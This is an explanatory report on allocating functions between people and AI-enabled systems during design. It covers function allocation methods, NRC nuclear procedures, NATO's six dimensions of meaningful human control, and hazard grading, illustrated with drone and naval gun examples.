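# Deciding during design where an AI system needs human oversight or human control, in weapons and in civilian uses

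## Functions, human oversight and human control: the basic ideas

AI-enabled systems rarely do a whole job alone. A car holds its lane on the motorway while the driver watches the road. Hospital software marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a doctor makes the diagnosis. In air defence, a computer tracks and classifies incoming objects while a crew either gives the order to fire or has a few seconds to stop the computer from firing. Before each system was built, its designers chose, sometimes without noticing, which parts of the work a person must perform, approve or supervise, and which a person must at least be able to stop.

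Engineers call this choice function allocation. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US nuclear regulator, describes it as dividing the functions needed to reach a set of goals between people and machines, to use the strengths of each and limit the effect of their weaknesses. The designer first asks whether the machine must do everything, for instance for safety, and whether it can. Both are seldom true, so people and machines end up sharing most work.

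### Why functions and not whole systems

A function is one thing that a system does, such as navigating, classifying an object or releasing a weapon. Take a small delivery drone that carries a parcel from a depot to a garden. Nobody can usefully say how much human control "the drone" needs, because it does several things at different speeds and with different consequences. One plausible division of the work looks like this:

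| Function | Time to act | Harm if it goes wrong | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying level in gusts | Milliseconds | Crash | None in flight; engineers test the software beforehand |
| Avoiding a bird or a cable | A second or two | Crash, injury | Limits on speed and distance, set before take-off |
| Choosing and changing the route | Minutes | Delay, or flight over a crowd | A remote operator watches and can override |
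| Releasing the parcel | Half a minute of hovering | Injury to someone below | The operator checks the camera image and approves |

A delivery drone would crash in the first gust of wind if a person had to approve everything it did, because approval would come too late to steady it. Letting the drone do everything alone would avoid that problem, but nobody would check for a child below before it released the parcel.

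Calling a machine "autonomous" obscures these differences. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of the cars in the Urban Challenge, a driverless race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. The cars were fully autonomous on the set course but far from autonomous at a related task such as going to the shop for groceries. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Autonomy depends on the machine, the task and the situation, so a designer has to name the task before asking what role a person should have.

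### Control and oversight

Lawyers, officials and engineers use the central terms inconsistently. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, found no common understanding of "human oversight" across the disciplines that work on it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, show that computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for a worker who labels examples for a learning program and for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. European law adds to the confusion. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which many readers take to mean that a person must take part in the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes a different role, requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

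From here on, human control means a person's ability to make informed choices in time to bring about or prevent an effect of the system. Human oversight means watching a system that acts unless someone intervenes, with the authority and means to correct or stop it. Oversight is one way of exercising control. An operator who approves each parcel release by a delivery drone has control without oversight in this sense, as does a planner who closes off the airspace above a school before take-off. Someone who watches the video feed but cannot stop the drone has neither control nor oversight.

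Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly. Their definition includes developers who study weeks of logs and compliance officers who can order a model's retraining. It also requires oversight to be deliberate, a condition any designer can adopt. An organisation must assign the job to particular people and train them for it, and merely having staff near the machine does not count.

### In the loop, on the loop, and limits set beforehand

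In phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop", the loop is the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Baum and Laux define these phrases by a person's causal role instead of their position relative to the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, a role they compare to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default and the person can step in to prevent, change or override it, which they compare to a switch.

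To apply the test, a designer asks what happens when the person does nothing. If the parcel stays on the drone, the operator is in the loop for release. If it drops after ten seconds unless the operator objects, the operator is on the loop, even if the two screens look alike. A person whose signature is required is in the loop even if they sign everything unread, so the test identifies a person's role without showing whether they do any good in it.

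One person can have different roles for different functions of the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver may still have a role in emergency braking, by adjusting the system's sensitivity in advance. This is prior control, which people set before use, for example through limits on area, time, target type or permitted behaviour. It may be the only kind of control available for functions that act faster than people can react. Baum and Laux, who call it "anticipatory", count it as human involvement only if people set the limits for a particular deployment and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. By that standard, a map of closed airspace that nobody can update is a design feature rather than human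 involvement.

Watching and reviewing also differ in timing. An operator who watches the flight live can still save the current delivery, but a manager who reads the logs every Friday can only improve later ones.

### From lists to levels to stages

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up the first well-known method of allocation, a list of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. In the version that Dickerson and colleagues reproduce, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information for short periods, computing and doing many things at once.

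Part of the list is out of date, since AI now matches or beats people at some of the tasks in the human column. A more serious fault, present from the start, is that it compares abilities one by one and offers no procedure for dividing up a complex system. It also encourages what Johnson and colleagues call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over one activity and leave the rest of the work unchanged. A pilot who switches from steering to monitoring, for example, has a different job and needs different information.

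In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. No robot could then do these vehicles' work without a human operator, so they described the arrangements between full manual control and full automation. Later writers condensed their scheme into ten levels. The right-hand column below applies Baum and Laux's test to each level.

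| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Recommends one | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
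| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own program calls for it | The computer acts |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | The computer acts |

Baum and Laux point out that the person's role changes in kind between level 5 and level 6, from approving an action before the system can take it to being able to veto an action the system will otherwise take.

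Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale for "a single elemental decisive step", in the words of their table's title. Others applied it to entire systems, and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken it. Giving the whole delivery drone a single level would mean averaging level 10 for staying upright with level 5 for releasing the parcel, and the average would describe neither function.

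Even one function can be too large a unit. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In the parcel release, the camera gathers the image automatically, software analyses it and marks the garden as clear, the operator decides, and a motor opens the hatch. Only the third stage is manual. If the software misses a child behind a hedge and the screen shows only a green "clear" symbol, the operator still decides, but relies entirely on the software's analysis. Johnson and colleagues similarly argue that whoever filters the options may hold more power than whoever picks one.

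Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each choice first by its effect on the human operator's performance, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. But Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in complex plants, agree with a critic of such models that their predictions of operator performance often don't match behaviour in real operating environments. The models' levels and stages of automation give designers a good vocabulary for describing a design, but only weak evidence that it will work.

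### A civilian template: the nuclear procedure

Nuclear engineering has the most fully documented routine for making this choice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets it out in NUREG-0711 (third revision, 2012), the guidance its staff use to review human factors in a plant's design. The applicant does the analysis, and the staff check it.

The work begins with functional requirements analysis. Designers list what the plant must do to keep the public safe and generate power, then break each function down until they reach a piece of equipment or a human action. For example, they break down ensuring safety into removing heat from the reactor, then into a cooling process called feed and bleed, a pressure relief system, and finally a single valve. For each high-level function, they record which conditions require it and which readings would show that it is available, running, achieving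 its purpose, or safe to end.

The next step is function allocation, for which the NRC lists five options: manual control, shared operation, operation by consent (the automation takes over when staff direct it to), operation by exception (it runs alone except in predefined situations) and full automation. The applicant must give a technical basis for every choice. Very short response times, constant repetition and a need for great precision are reasons to automate a function. For example, if an action must follow within seconds of a pump failure, operators will probably not recognise the failure and respond in time. Reasons to give a function to a person include a need for knowledge and judgement, and the need to keep staff alert and informed enough to take over later. Designers then consider together all the tasks they have given to people, including monitoring the automation and stepping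 in when it fails, because tasks that are reasonable one at a time can be impossible in combination.

Task analysis tests whether people can do what the allocation assumes. For the human actions that matter most to safety, the applicant works out the time available from the physics of the accident, and the time required from a documented sequence of steps that includes noticing and diagnosing the problem. The sequence may use only the alarms, displays and controls that would still work in that accident. The time required, plus a margin, must fit within the time available. Suppose the drone's camera picks up a cable two seconds before impact and a remote operator needs four seconds to notice it, understand it and steer away. The designer can find this problem before anything is built, and must then give avoidance to the machine or slow the drone down.

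Dickerson and colleagues note that the routine's technical basis for allocation dates from 1983, and they doubt that it fits machines that adapt as they run. The time comparison also depends on engineers foreseeing the accident. US regulators have nonetheless extended the approach. A new licensing route for advanced reactors makes both the functional analysis and the allocation compulsory. The route is optional and has been in force since 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The rule's text, in the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, lets applicants assign a safety function to human action, automation, engineered safety features or the inherent properties of the reactor. Some hazards need neither an operator nor a computer if the design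 removes them, as it would if a drone's airframe were too light to hurt anyone.

### Why require a person

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons for oversight into legal, ethical and practical ones. The practical reasons are of two kinds, safety and performance, which can conflict.

Some laws require a human role, as the two European articles do, and international humanitarian law, the law governing the conduct of war, places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. The ethical reason for a human role is that certain decisions call for someone who can judge whether an outcome is fair and answer for it afterwards. The safety reason is that a person provides a second barrier and may catch a malfunction or a situation the engineers did not foresee. The performance reason is that a person may do the function better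 than the machine, or the two together may do better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues call this last result synergy and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight, harder to achieve than spotting errors or taking over after a failure.

A designer should know which reason supports each human role, because better software can remove some reasons but not others. If the operator approves parcel releases only because people spot children better than software does, that reason no longer applies once the software catches up. If the operator is there because someone must answer for an injury, the role is still needed however much the software improves. Performance can also be a reason to keep people out, as in the gust of wind example.

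### When the human role is empty

Putting a person in the right place does not make that person effective. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A machine can influence people even when a decision formally requires their approval. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen (2019) in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions and sometimes made them less accurate or less fair. Having a person intervene only when needed, rather than approve each decision, creates another problem. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation, in which the remaining human task often becomes harder while the person gets less practice at it.

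Nominal human control is a different failure, in which a person has a role on paper but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. Gaube and colleagues warn that such roles create an illusion of control and leave people responsible for harm they had no power to prevent. Faas and colleagues found a mild version in their field study, in which eight university tutors spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The team used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference. A study of eight tutors on one course is weak evidence about oversight in general, but their doubt came from the design of the process, and changes to the screen did not remove it.

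The two failures need different checks. Designers can detect nominal control during design by comparing the time available with the time required. Automation bias affects people who could have changed the outcome but did not, so designers have to look for it by watching real operators at work, including on cases where the machine is wrong.

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough real control over a system to bear legal and moral responsibility for what it does. The term is used mainly in the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and its exact content remains in dispute. In an influential philosophical account from 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant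 facts in its environment (tracking), and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for it (tracing). An engineer cannot determine from either condition how many seconds an operator needs or what the screen has to show.

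## NATO's six conditions for human control, turned into design requirements

Defence researchers from NATO countries have tried to describe human control in terms that engineers can design for and test. NATO's Science and Technology Organization first set up an exploratory team to work out what "meaningful human control" means for AI-based systems. A successor group, HFM-330, named after the organisation's Human Factors and Medicine panel, studied the subject for four years. Its members came from at least seven countries, including Australia, which is not a NATO member.

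The campaign organisation Article 36 had popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate on autonomous weapons, which a UN group of governmental experts had discussed for years. The NATO researchers also studied intelligence tools and planning aids. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the reason. Software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile doesn't fire a weapon, but someone may later use force because of its labels. Van Diggelen, a member of HFM-330, and his co-authors cite an analysis that divides the path from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack into 24 stages, of which a study confined to the weapon would cover only the last few. Tools that never contribute to an attack can still harm people, for example by invading their privacy.

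### The six dimensions

The exploratory team divided control into six dimensions. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish, 2024) describes each as a matter of degree that can change during an operation. Boardman and McNeish both work at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and Boardman belonged to HFM-330. Examples show the two ends of each scale.

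**Freedom of choice** is how freely the user can choose among all the courses of action that exist. At the high end, an officer planning a supply run can take any road on the map, including roads the software never proposed, or cancel the run. At the low end, the officer sees one route and an "accept" button. A menu of three routes gives less freedom than it appears to if the software has already discarded forty others.

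**Ability to affect behaviour** depends on the controls the designers provide. At the high end, an operator can redirect or abort the machine at any moment and can also limit in advance where it goes and what it does. At the low end, a weapon has no data link, so nobody can recall it after launch. This ability differs from freedom of choice, because an officer may be free to decide that an attack should stop and still have no means of stopping it.

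**Time** is how long a person has to take in information, decide and act. An analyst may have a day to study a photograph, while a gun crew may have two seconds before impact.

**Situation understanding** means having an accurate enough picture of the world outside the machine. An operator may have live video from several angles and know where civilians and friendly troops are, or may have only a map icon last updated an hour ago.

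**System understanding** is how well a person knows the system's current state, where its information comes from and how good it is, and why it makes its recommendations. At the high end, an analyst can see that a "hostile" label is based on one blurred image, while at the low end the screen shows only the label and doesn't indicate that a camera has failed.

**Prediction** is the user's ability to foresee how the system will behave in different circumstances. A crew with little of this ability finds out during the mission that the software loses small boats in fog, which a rehearsal in fog would have shown them. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that systems following preprogrammed instructions usually behave the same way each time, while those that adapt to their surroundings are harder to predict and so harder to control.

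HFM-330 condensed the six conditions into a working description of control as the ability to make informed choices in time to bring about or prevent an effect. "Informed" covers the last three conditions. Boardman and McNeish give no rule for combining the scores, but an average would be misleading, because a person with unlimited time and perfect information but no working controls has no control.

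### Meaningful control and effective control

In an earlier paper, Boardman and Fiona Butcher distinguished *meaningful* human control, which serves legal and ethical obligations, from *effective* human control, which serves the system's performance and military success. The two often call for the same design, because an operator who can see clearly and act in time is more likely both to obey the law and to hit the right target.

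The two aims can also conflict. A designer who requires a person to approve every action for legal reasons may slow a defensive system so much that it can't respond before a missile arrives. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that rejecting a robot because it cannot meet the standard in all conditions may put soldiers in the line of fire instead, which could itself be immoral. A designer can also increase the area searched or the number of alerts cleared by showing fewer options and less explanation, or by giving one operator twenty drones to watch, but the operator would then understand less of each decision. A test of performance alone would miss that loss, so a project needs to measure each aim separately.

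Boardman and McNeish list things besides speed that can rule out live supervision: jammed communications, more machines than people can watch, and information too complex to absorb. Where people have to rely on prior control, they must think through the legal and moral contingencies before the mission begins.

### From a dimension to a "shall"

In systems engineering, a requirement must be precise enough for a customer to test the delivered product against it. "The system shall be under meaningful human control" is too vague for that, so HFM-330 drafted example requirements for each dimension, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce. Under the example for time, the system shall provide "sufficient time" for a trained person to understand the situation and the system's state, predict its behaviour, decide, and carry out the decision. The words "sufficient time" are in brackets as a placeholder,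 which each project must replace with a measurable value. Each project must also write an acceptance test, which will often involve real users in a live or simulated setting.

Most of the other requirements leave similar terms undefined, such as "sufficient functionality" and "sufficiently accurate" understanding. One requirement without such terms is that people shall be able to constrain the system's effects, for example by time, area or permitted behaviour. This makes prior control a standard feature. Two requirements cover situation understanding, one for the present situation and one for the likely future situation in which the system will act unsupervised. All the requirements assume an "appropriately trained" user, and a further requirement is that someone must provide suitable places to train.

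The time requirement affects every other dimension, because operators need time to acquire each kind of understanding. A more detailed display may help an operator understand the situation but take so long to read that too little time is left to act.

### An illustration: a gun and a labelling tool

Suppose a naval supply ship at anchor has two AI-enabled systems. A gun defends the ship against small uncrewed boats carrying explosives, but it fires only after an operator approves the target. A separate tool labels every vessel within 12 kilometres as fishing, merchant, military or "possible threat", and an officer confirms each threat label before other ships receive it. The values below are invented for illustration.

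| Dimension | The gun system shall... | The labelling tool shall... |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Let the operator fire, hold fire, send a warning or pick another target | Let the officer accept, change or delete any label, or enter "unknown" |
| Ability to affect behaviour | Cease fire within 1 second of a stop command, and never fire outside the sectors and hours the commander has set | Withdraw a corrected label from every receiving ship within 10 seconds |
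| Time | Leave the operator 35 seconds per target, with a further 20 seconds in reserve | Leave the officer 4 minutes per threat label |
| Situation understanding | Show images from which operators tell crewed from uncrewed boats in 98 of 100 trials | Show tracks and images from which officers identify the vessel type in 95 of 100 trials |
| System understanding | Show the gun's current target and any failed sensor, so that operators report both correctly in 99 of 100 checks | Show the source and age of the data, so that officers catch 18 of 20 deliberately wrong labels |
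| Prediction | Give enough information for operators to foresee where rounds will land in 95 of 100 simulated firings | Give enough information for officers to foresee when labels will be unreliable in 9 of 10 scenarios |

The time available to the gun depends on the boat's distance and speed. The boat travels at 20 metres per second, the sensors detect it at 2,000 metres, and the gun must stop it at least 400 metres from the ship. That leaves 1,600 metres, which the boat covers in 80 seconds.

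| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Software detects and classifies the boat | 10 |
| Operator notices the alert | 3 |
| Operator studies the live image | 12 |
| Operator checks the gun's target and the sensors | 6 |
| Operator works out where the rounds will go | 8 |
| Operator decides and gives the command | 6 |
| Gun aims, fires and stops the boat | 15 |
| **Total** | **60** |

The required 20 seconds remain in reserve when one boat is detected, but not when two are detected together. The operator would finish with the second boat after 80 seconds, and the gun would stop it after 95, only 100 metres from the ship. With a second operator working in parallel, the gun would stop the second boat after 75 seconds, which is in time but leaves only 5 seconds in reserve. Detecting boats at 2,700 metres would restore the full 20 seconds with a single operator. The commander could also close an area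 of water and authorise the gun to fire at any uncrewed boat inside it. That would save the most time, but the commander would have to judge who might stray into the area before anyone had seen a boat.

No redesign of the screen would give the operator time to approve firing at each incoming missile. At 300 metres per second, a missile detected 10 kilometres away arrives in about 33 seconds, and the operator's steps alone take 35 seconds. According to Van Diggelen and colleagues, navies use the autonomous mode of Goalkeeper, an anti-missile gun system from Thales, only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are clearly identifiable and falling debris does less harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its moral operational design domain. If no such conditions exist for a system, its domain is empty, which amounts to a ban.

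Time is a much smaller problem for the labelling tool. A vessel moving at 10 metres per second takes 15 minutes to close from 12 kilometres to 3, where another ship might act on its label, and the officer needs four. Even with eleven minutes to spare, the officer can still confirm a wrong label if the screen doesn't show how little evidence supports it. The gun's operator may then see "possible threat" beside a fishing boat and look less carefully at the image. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can have control over each system separately and lose it when the systems work together.

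### Control before, during and after use

What the operator can do in those 35 seconds depends on earlier decisions by people who will never operate the system, including those who chose the sensor, set the firing sectors and trained the crew. Boardman and McNeish present three diagrams of how such decisions contribute to control throughout a system's life.

The UK submitted one of them, nicknamed the "sunrise" diagram for its layered shape, to the UN expert group in 2020. The inner layer divides a weapon's life into six stages, the next gives typical activities at each stage, and the outer layer adds influences such as regulation and standards. The diagram is mainly useful for finding everyone who can affect control, including people far from the battlefield.

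Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues devised a grid with three layers (governance, socio-technical and engineering) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). Legal review of a new weapon belongs to governance before deployment. Mission-specific limits on behaviour belong to engineering during deployment, and analysis of serious incidents belongs to the socio-technical layer after deployment. Function allocation is only one entry in one of the nine boxes, which suggests that many other things must also go right for an allocation to work as its designers intended.

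HFM-330's diagram shows a system moving through design, testing, training and mission planning, the mission itself, and a debrief. Law, policy and organisational culture influence every stage. The sequence repeats because a change of policy, a new environment or a retrained model can require redesign and new tests, sometimes in the field. Boardman and McNeish think design could affect a person's role more than any other stage. They recommend treating the loss of appropriate human involvement as a project risk and reviewing it regularly against the allocation of functions and the results of user tests. They also cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello's argument that control over design is more stringent than control during use, because it does not assume that an operator who can intervene will understand why the machine is behaving as it is.

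Spreading control across so many people can lead to the "problem of many hands", which Van Diggelen and colleagues discuss, where nobody can pin responsibility for an outcome on any one person. A designer who adds a safeguard at every stage may therefore make a system safer but make it harder to say who is responsible for a death. Boardman and McNeish call for clear lines of accountability and a record of who is responsible for which effects, neither of which a console can provide.

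NATO STO published HFM-330's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, in December 2025. The report classifies control by whether one person or several exercise it, in real time or beforehand, and directly or indirectly. It then offers 17 possible methods for securing control, including design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and organisational training.

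The group relates the methods to one another using a "holistic bowtie model", which connects the human-machine system with organisations, societies and the wider environment. Several group members had already described the model in a book chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024). Designers can use the model to see what a method leaves uncovered. For example, a better display helps the individual operator but doesn't stop a headquarters from rewarding crews for speed.

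The group concluded that no universal solution exists and recommended involving stakeholders from early in development. The trade publication Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group hopes its methods will form a basis for further research. The methods are candidates, and a project could adopt several of them without showing that its operators have enough control.

### Dividing the work in a human-machine team

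The six dimensions describe how good a person's control is, but not which decisions a designer should give that person. Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO propose that people make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. Under their rule, machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made, but may not make their own.

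To apply the rule, they drew ten team design patterns, which are reusable diagrams of who does what and when. Their running example is a surveillance drone that may come across civilians. The drone can fly low to inspect thoroughly or fly high to protect people's privacy.

| Pattern | What happens with the drone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human takes over | A person watches the flight and chooses the height when civilians appear | The person must stay alert and ready throughout |
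| Human decides beforehand | A person forbids low flight over civilians, and the drone obeys | The person cannot foresee every situation |
| Both | A person sets limits beforehand and makes the final choice on the spot | Needs a working link and time to choose |
| Machine calls for help | The drone recognises a moral question and hands it to a person | A question the drone fails to recognise never reaches anyone |
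| Machine decides | The drone weighs the values itself, using a computer model of morality | Critics deny that this is human control at all |

The remaining patterns are simpler building blocks or variants, such as several people setting the limits together, or a machine that predicts risks and collateral damage to help a person decide. The paper recommends making moral decisions as early as possible, when people have time to deliberate, and using real-time control for late adjustments, when they have better information. It describes machine morality as immature, but says that a model whose values all come from people might count as indirect human control, and that this could be the only feasible form of prior control in very complex tasks.

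The rule is hard to apply because no clear boundary separates carrying out a decision from making one. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that its crew made at launch. A naval mine that explodes on recognising a ship's sound has a less precise instruction, and an uncrewed vessel that "neutralises" whatever it classifies as a threat has a vaguer one still. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that the boundary is unclear and leave the matter to expert judgement. Their definition of a moral decision is also very broad. Almost any movement of a camera drone affects someone's privacy, so a designer who applied the rule strictly would have to involve a person in nearly everything.

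The group tried out its approach in a project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, using an imagined dog-shaped robot with the abilities the group expected such robots to have in about eight years. The robot carried cameras, heat sensors and microphones, but no weapon. In the scenario, an explosion hits a block of flats in a fictional country. One military team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots.

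Eight soldiers walked through the scenario on a treadmill in virtual reality and returned a week later for a workshop on the values at stake. Several thought human control was important but did not want the extra work of approving many of the robot's activities. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they could not tell what it was doing, and they worried about telling friend from foe. The researchers added requirements to limit communication and to keep soldiers aware of the robot's position and activity. More mundane problems also came up in the workshop. A camera 70 centimetres off the ground may miss a victim whom a standing person would see, and an enemy who spots the robot knows that troops are probably close behind.

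A simulation with eight soldiers cannot show how a real team would perform. The study also did not test the patterns, because the researchers had not yet assigned any to the teams. Much of the evidence about control was the soldiers' own sense of having it, and people can feel in control of a machine they could not stop. The researchers therefore propose two further measures: whether decision-makers had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they judge the team's decisions ethically appropriate in hindsight. The exercise did produce specific requirements, such as keeping the robot near its soldiers, before anyone had built the robot.

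### How much control is enough

The main weakness of the six dimensions is that they specify what to measure but not what score is acceptable. Boardman and McNeish acknowledge this. They leave the missing details to each project and write that developing specific methods needs significant further work. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) also finds it unclear how to turn meaningful human control into verifiable design requirements. A NATO STO symposium summary calls for robust ways to measure it.

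Boardman and McNeish reply that the values have to depend on context. The right amount of control varies with a system's purpose, surroundings, threats, time pressure, risks and legal regime, so a single number for all military AI would be wrong in almost every context. Their argument is incomplete but persuasive, because a minimum of 35 seconds would rule out Goalkeeper and place no useful limit on the labelling tool.

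Some of the values are much easier to derive from context than others. An engineer can calculate the time available to the gun operator from the boat's speed. But no calculation can show whether operators should recognise crewed boats in 98% of trials or 99.9%, because the choice depends on how many mistaken killings someone will tolerate. Freedom of choice is even harder to quantify, since ten poor options do not give an operator more control than two good ones. A project team that sets its own values may also be tempted to choose ones its product already meets. Someone outside the project, such as a military or legal authority, therefore needs to set the accuracy values and give reasons for them.

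Context also changes during use. Boardman and McNeish list rapid reassessment in the field as an unsolved problem. If fishing boats begin to anchor near the supply ship, 12 seconds with the live image may no longer be enough, and someone has to notice and have the authority to change the gun's settings.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) divides human control into awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon to the target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. NATO's six dimensions overlap with most of this list but leave out accountability, so an operator could score well on all six even if nobody had decided who would answer for a mistake.

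*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) aims to set out principles that hold for autonomous systems in any field. Its framework breaks a system into generic components and connects them with the people, organisations and processes involved, according to how close each is to the technology. Applied to the supply ship, it would cover the commander, the manufacturer and the ministry that wrote the rules, as well as the gun's operator. The NATO dimensions are more useful for the console itself, because each leads to something a tester can observe an operator doing. Neither scheme provides the missing numbers, and principles meant for every field are even less likely to provide them than requirements written for defence.

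## Listing a drone's functions and grading each one, with and without a weapon

A project needs a list of the system's functions, and a way to decide which of them deserve the most attention, before it can set values such as the gun operator's 35 seconds. Several published methods cover these steps, and applying them to a hypothetical drone can show what each one adds.

A mountain rescue team flies the unarmed version to look for missing walkers. The drone weighs five kilograms, has guarded rotors and a parachute, and carries a small kit with a blanket and a radio. An army flies the armed version, which has the same airframe and software but carries an explosive charge instead of the kit. Both versions have six functions: navigation, obstacle avoidance, recognising people, proposing a target, releasing the payload, and acting when the radio link is lost. For the rescue team, the target is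 the spot where the kit should land.

### Listing the functions

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) objects to treating autonomous weapons as a class of weapon, like landmines or chemical weapons. Designers can add autonomous capabilities to almost any weapon, and most modern weapons have several. The note, written for an international commission on military AI, therefore recommends that developers and regulators examine capabilities one at a time.

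They propose a public database that lists each capability's technical description, intended uses, programming techniques and known risks. The developer of a particular system would keep a mostly confidential database with eleven categories. Four would repeat the public categories for that system, and two would cover its internal components (such as sensors and code) and external ones (such as networks and users' inputs). The other five would cover stages of the system's life: design, procurement and manufacture, testing, training, and deployment.

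Facial recognition is the worked example. The public entry separates three ways of using it against people: confirming that someone is a particular person, picking a particular person out in a public place, and targeting everyone with some characteristic, such as wearing glasses. Much of the longer entry consists of questions for the people working at each stage. Testers, for instance, have to find out whether the software can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, and what a recognition rate of 96% means in practice. If the armed drone films 1,000 people, of whom 10 are fighters, and labels 96% of each group correctly, it will flag about 10 fighters and 40 civilians, so four out of five people it flags will be civilians.

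Conn and colleagues describe path planning as generally uncontroversial, and the use of facial recognition to pick human targets as deeply controversial. The purpose of the output explains this difference better than the programming technique does, since a path planner may use machine learning to recognise obstacles, while an anti-personnel mine raises grave ethical problems without any AI. A path planner produces a route, and people come to harm only if something goes wrong. On the armed drone, facial recognition selects a person to attack, and someone has to justify that choice even when the software works properly. On the rescue drone, the same software finds people who want to be found, and the main danger is that it will miss them.

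Listing capabilities separately can hide what they do together. Conn and colleagues point out that recognition combined with good navigation might help a drone find a terrorist, but it might also help a dictator terrorise citizens. They ask developers to record the risks of such combinations and to test capabilities jointly as well as individually.

The life stages come partly from *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a white paper by IEEE, the engineers' professional body, on who makes which decisions and who answers for them over the life of a military system. An essay published by the Hoover Institution uses the framework to argue that people have the most control during political decisions and early research, and the least at the time of use, when the system is most autonomous. The life stages also draw on a "chain of responsibility" model, under which everyone who works on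 or with a system has a duty to take reasonable care over their own part. After an accident, investigators search the whole chain for whoever breached that duty.

The databases are still a proposal, and they have no scale for grading risks. Developers would flag some risks as high, but Conn and colleagues give no rule for deciding which ones.

### Grading functions by hazard

The US Defense Department's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, has such a scale. Engineers begin with the worst result that a mishap could have:

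- **Catastrophic:** death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million or more.
- **Marginal:** an injury that costs someone at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 or more.
- **Negligible:** anything less.

Environmental damage has its own thresholds in each class.

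For hardware, engineers combine severity with probability. For software, they cannot estimate from past data how likely a newly written function is to fail, so they combine severity with the amount of control the software has, which the standard divides into five categories. The result is a "software criticality index", where 1 is the most demanding grade.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
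|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls hardware, and nothing can safely intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: a person or another system must complete the command, and independent backups cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: informs an operator's decision, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
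| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Software that only displays information can also fall into category 2 if an operator must act on it immediately to prevent a mishap. It falls into category 3 if people use it for critical decisions and several independent backups exist.

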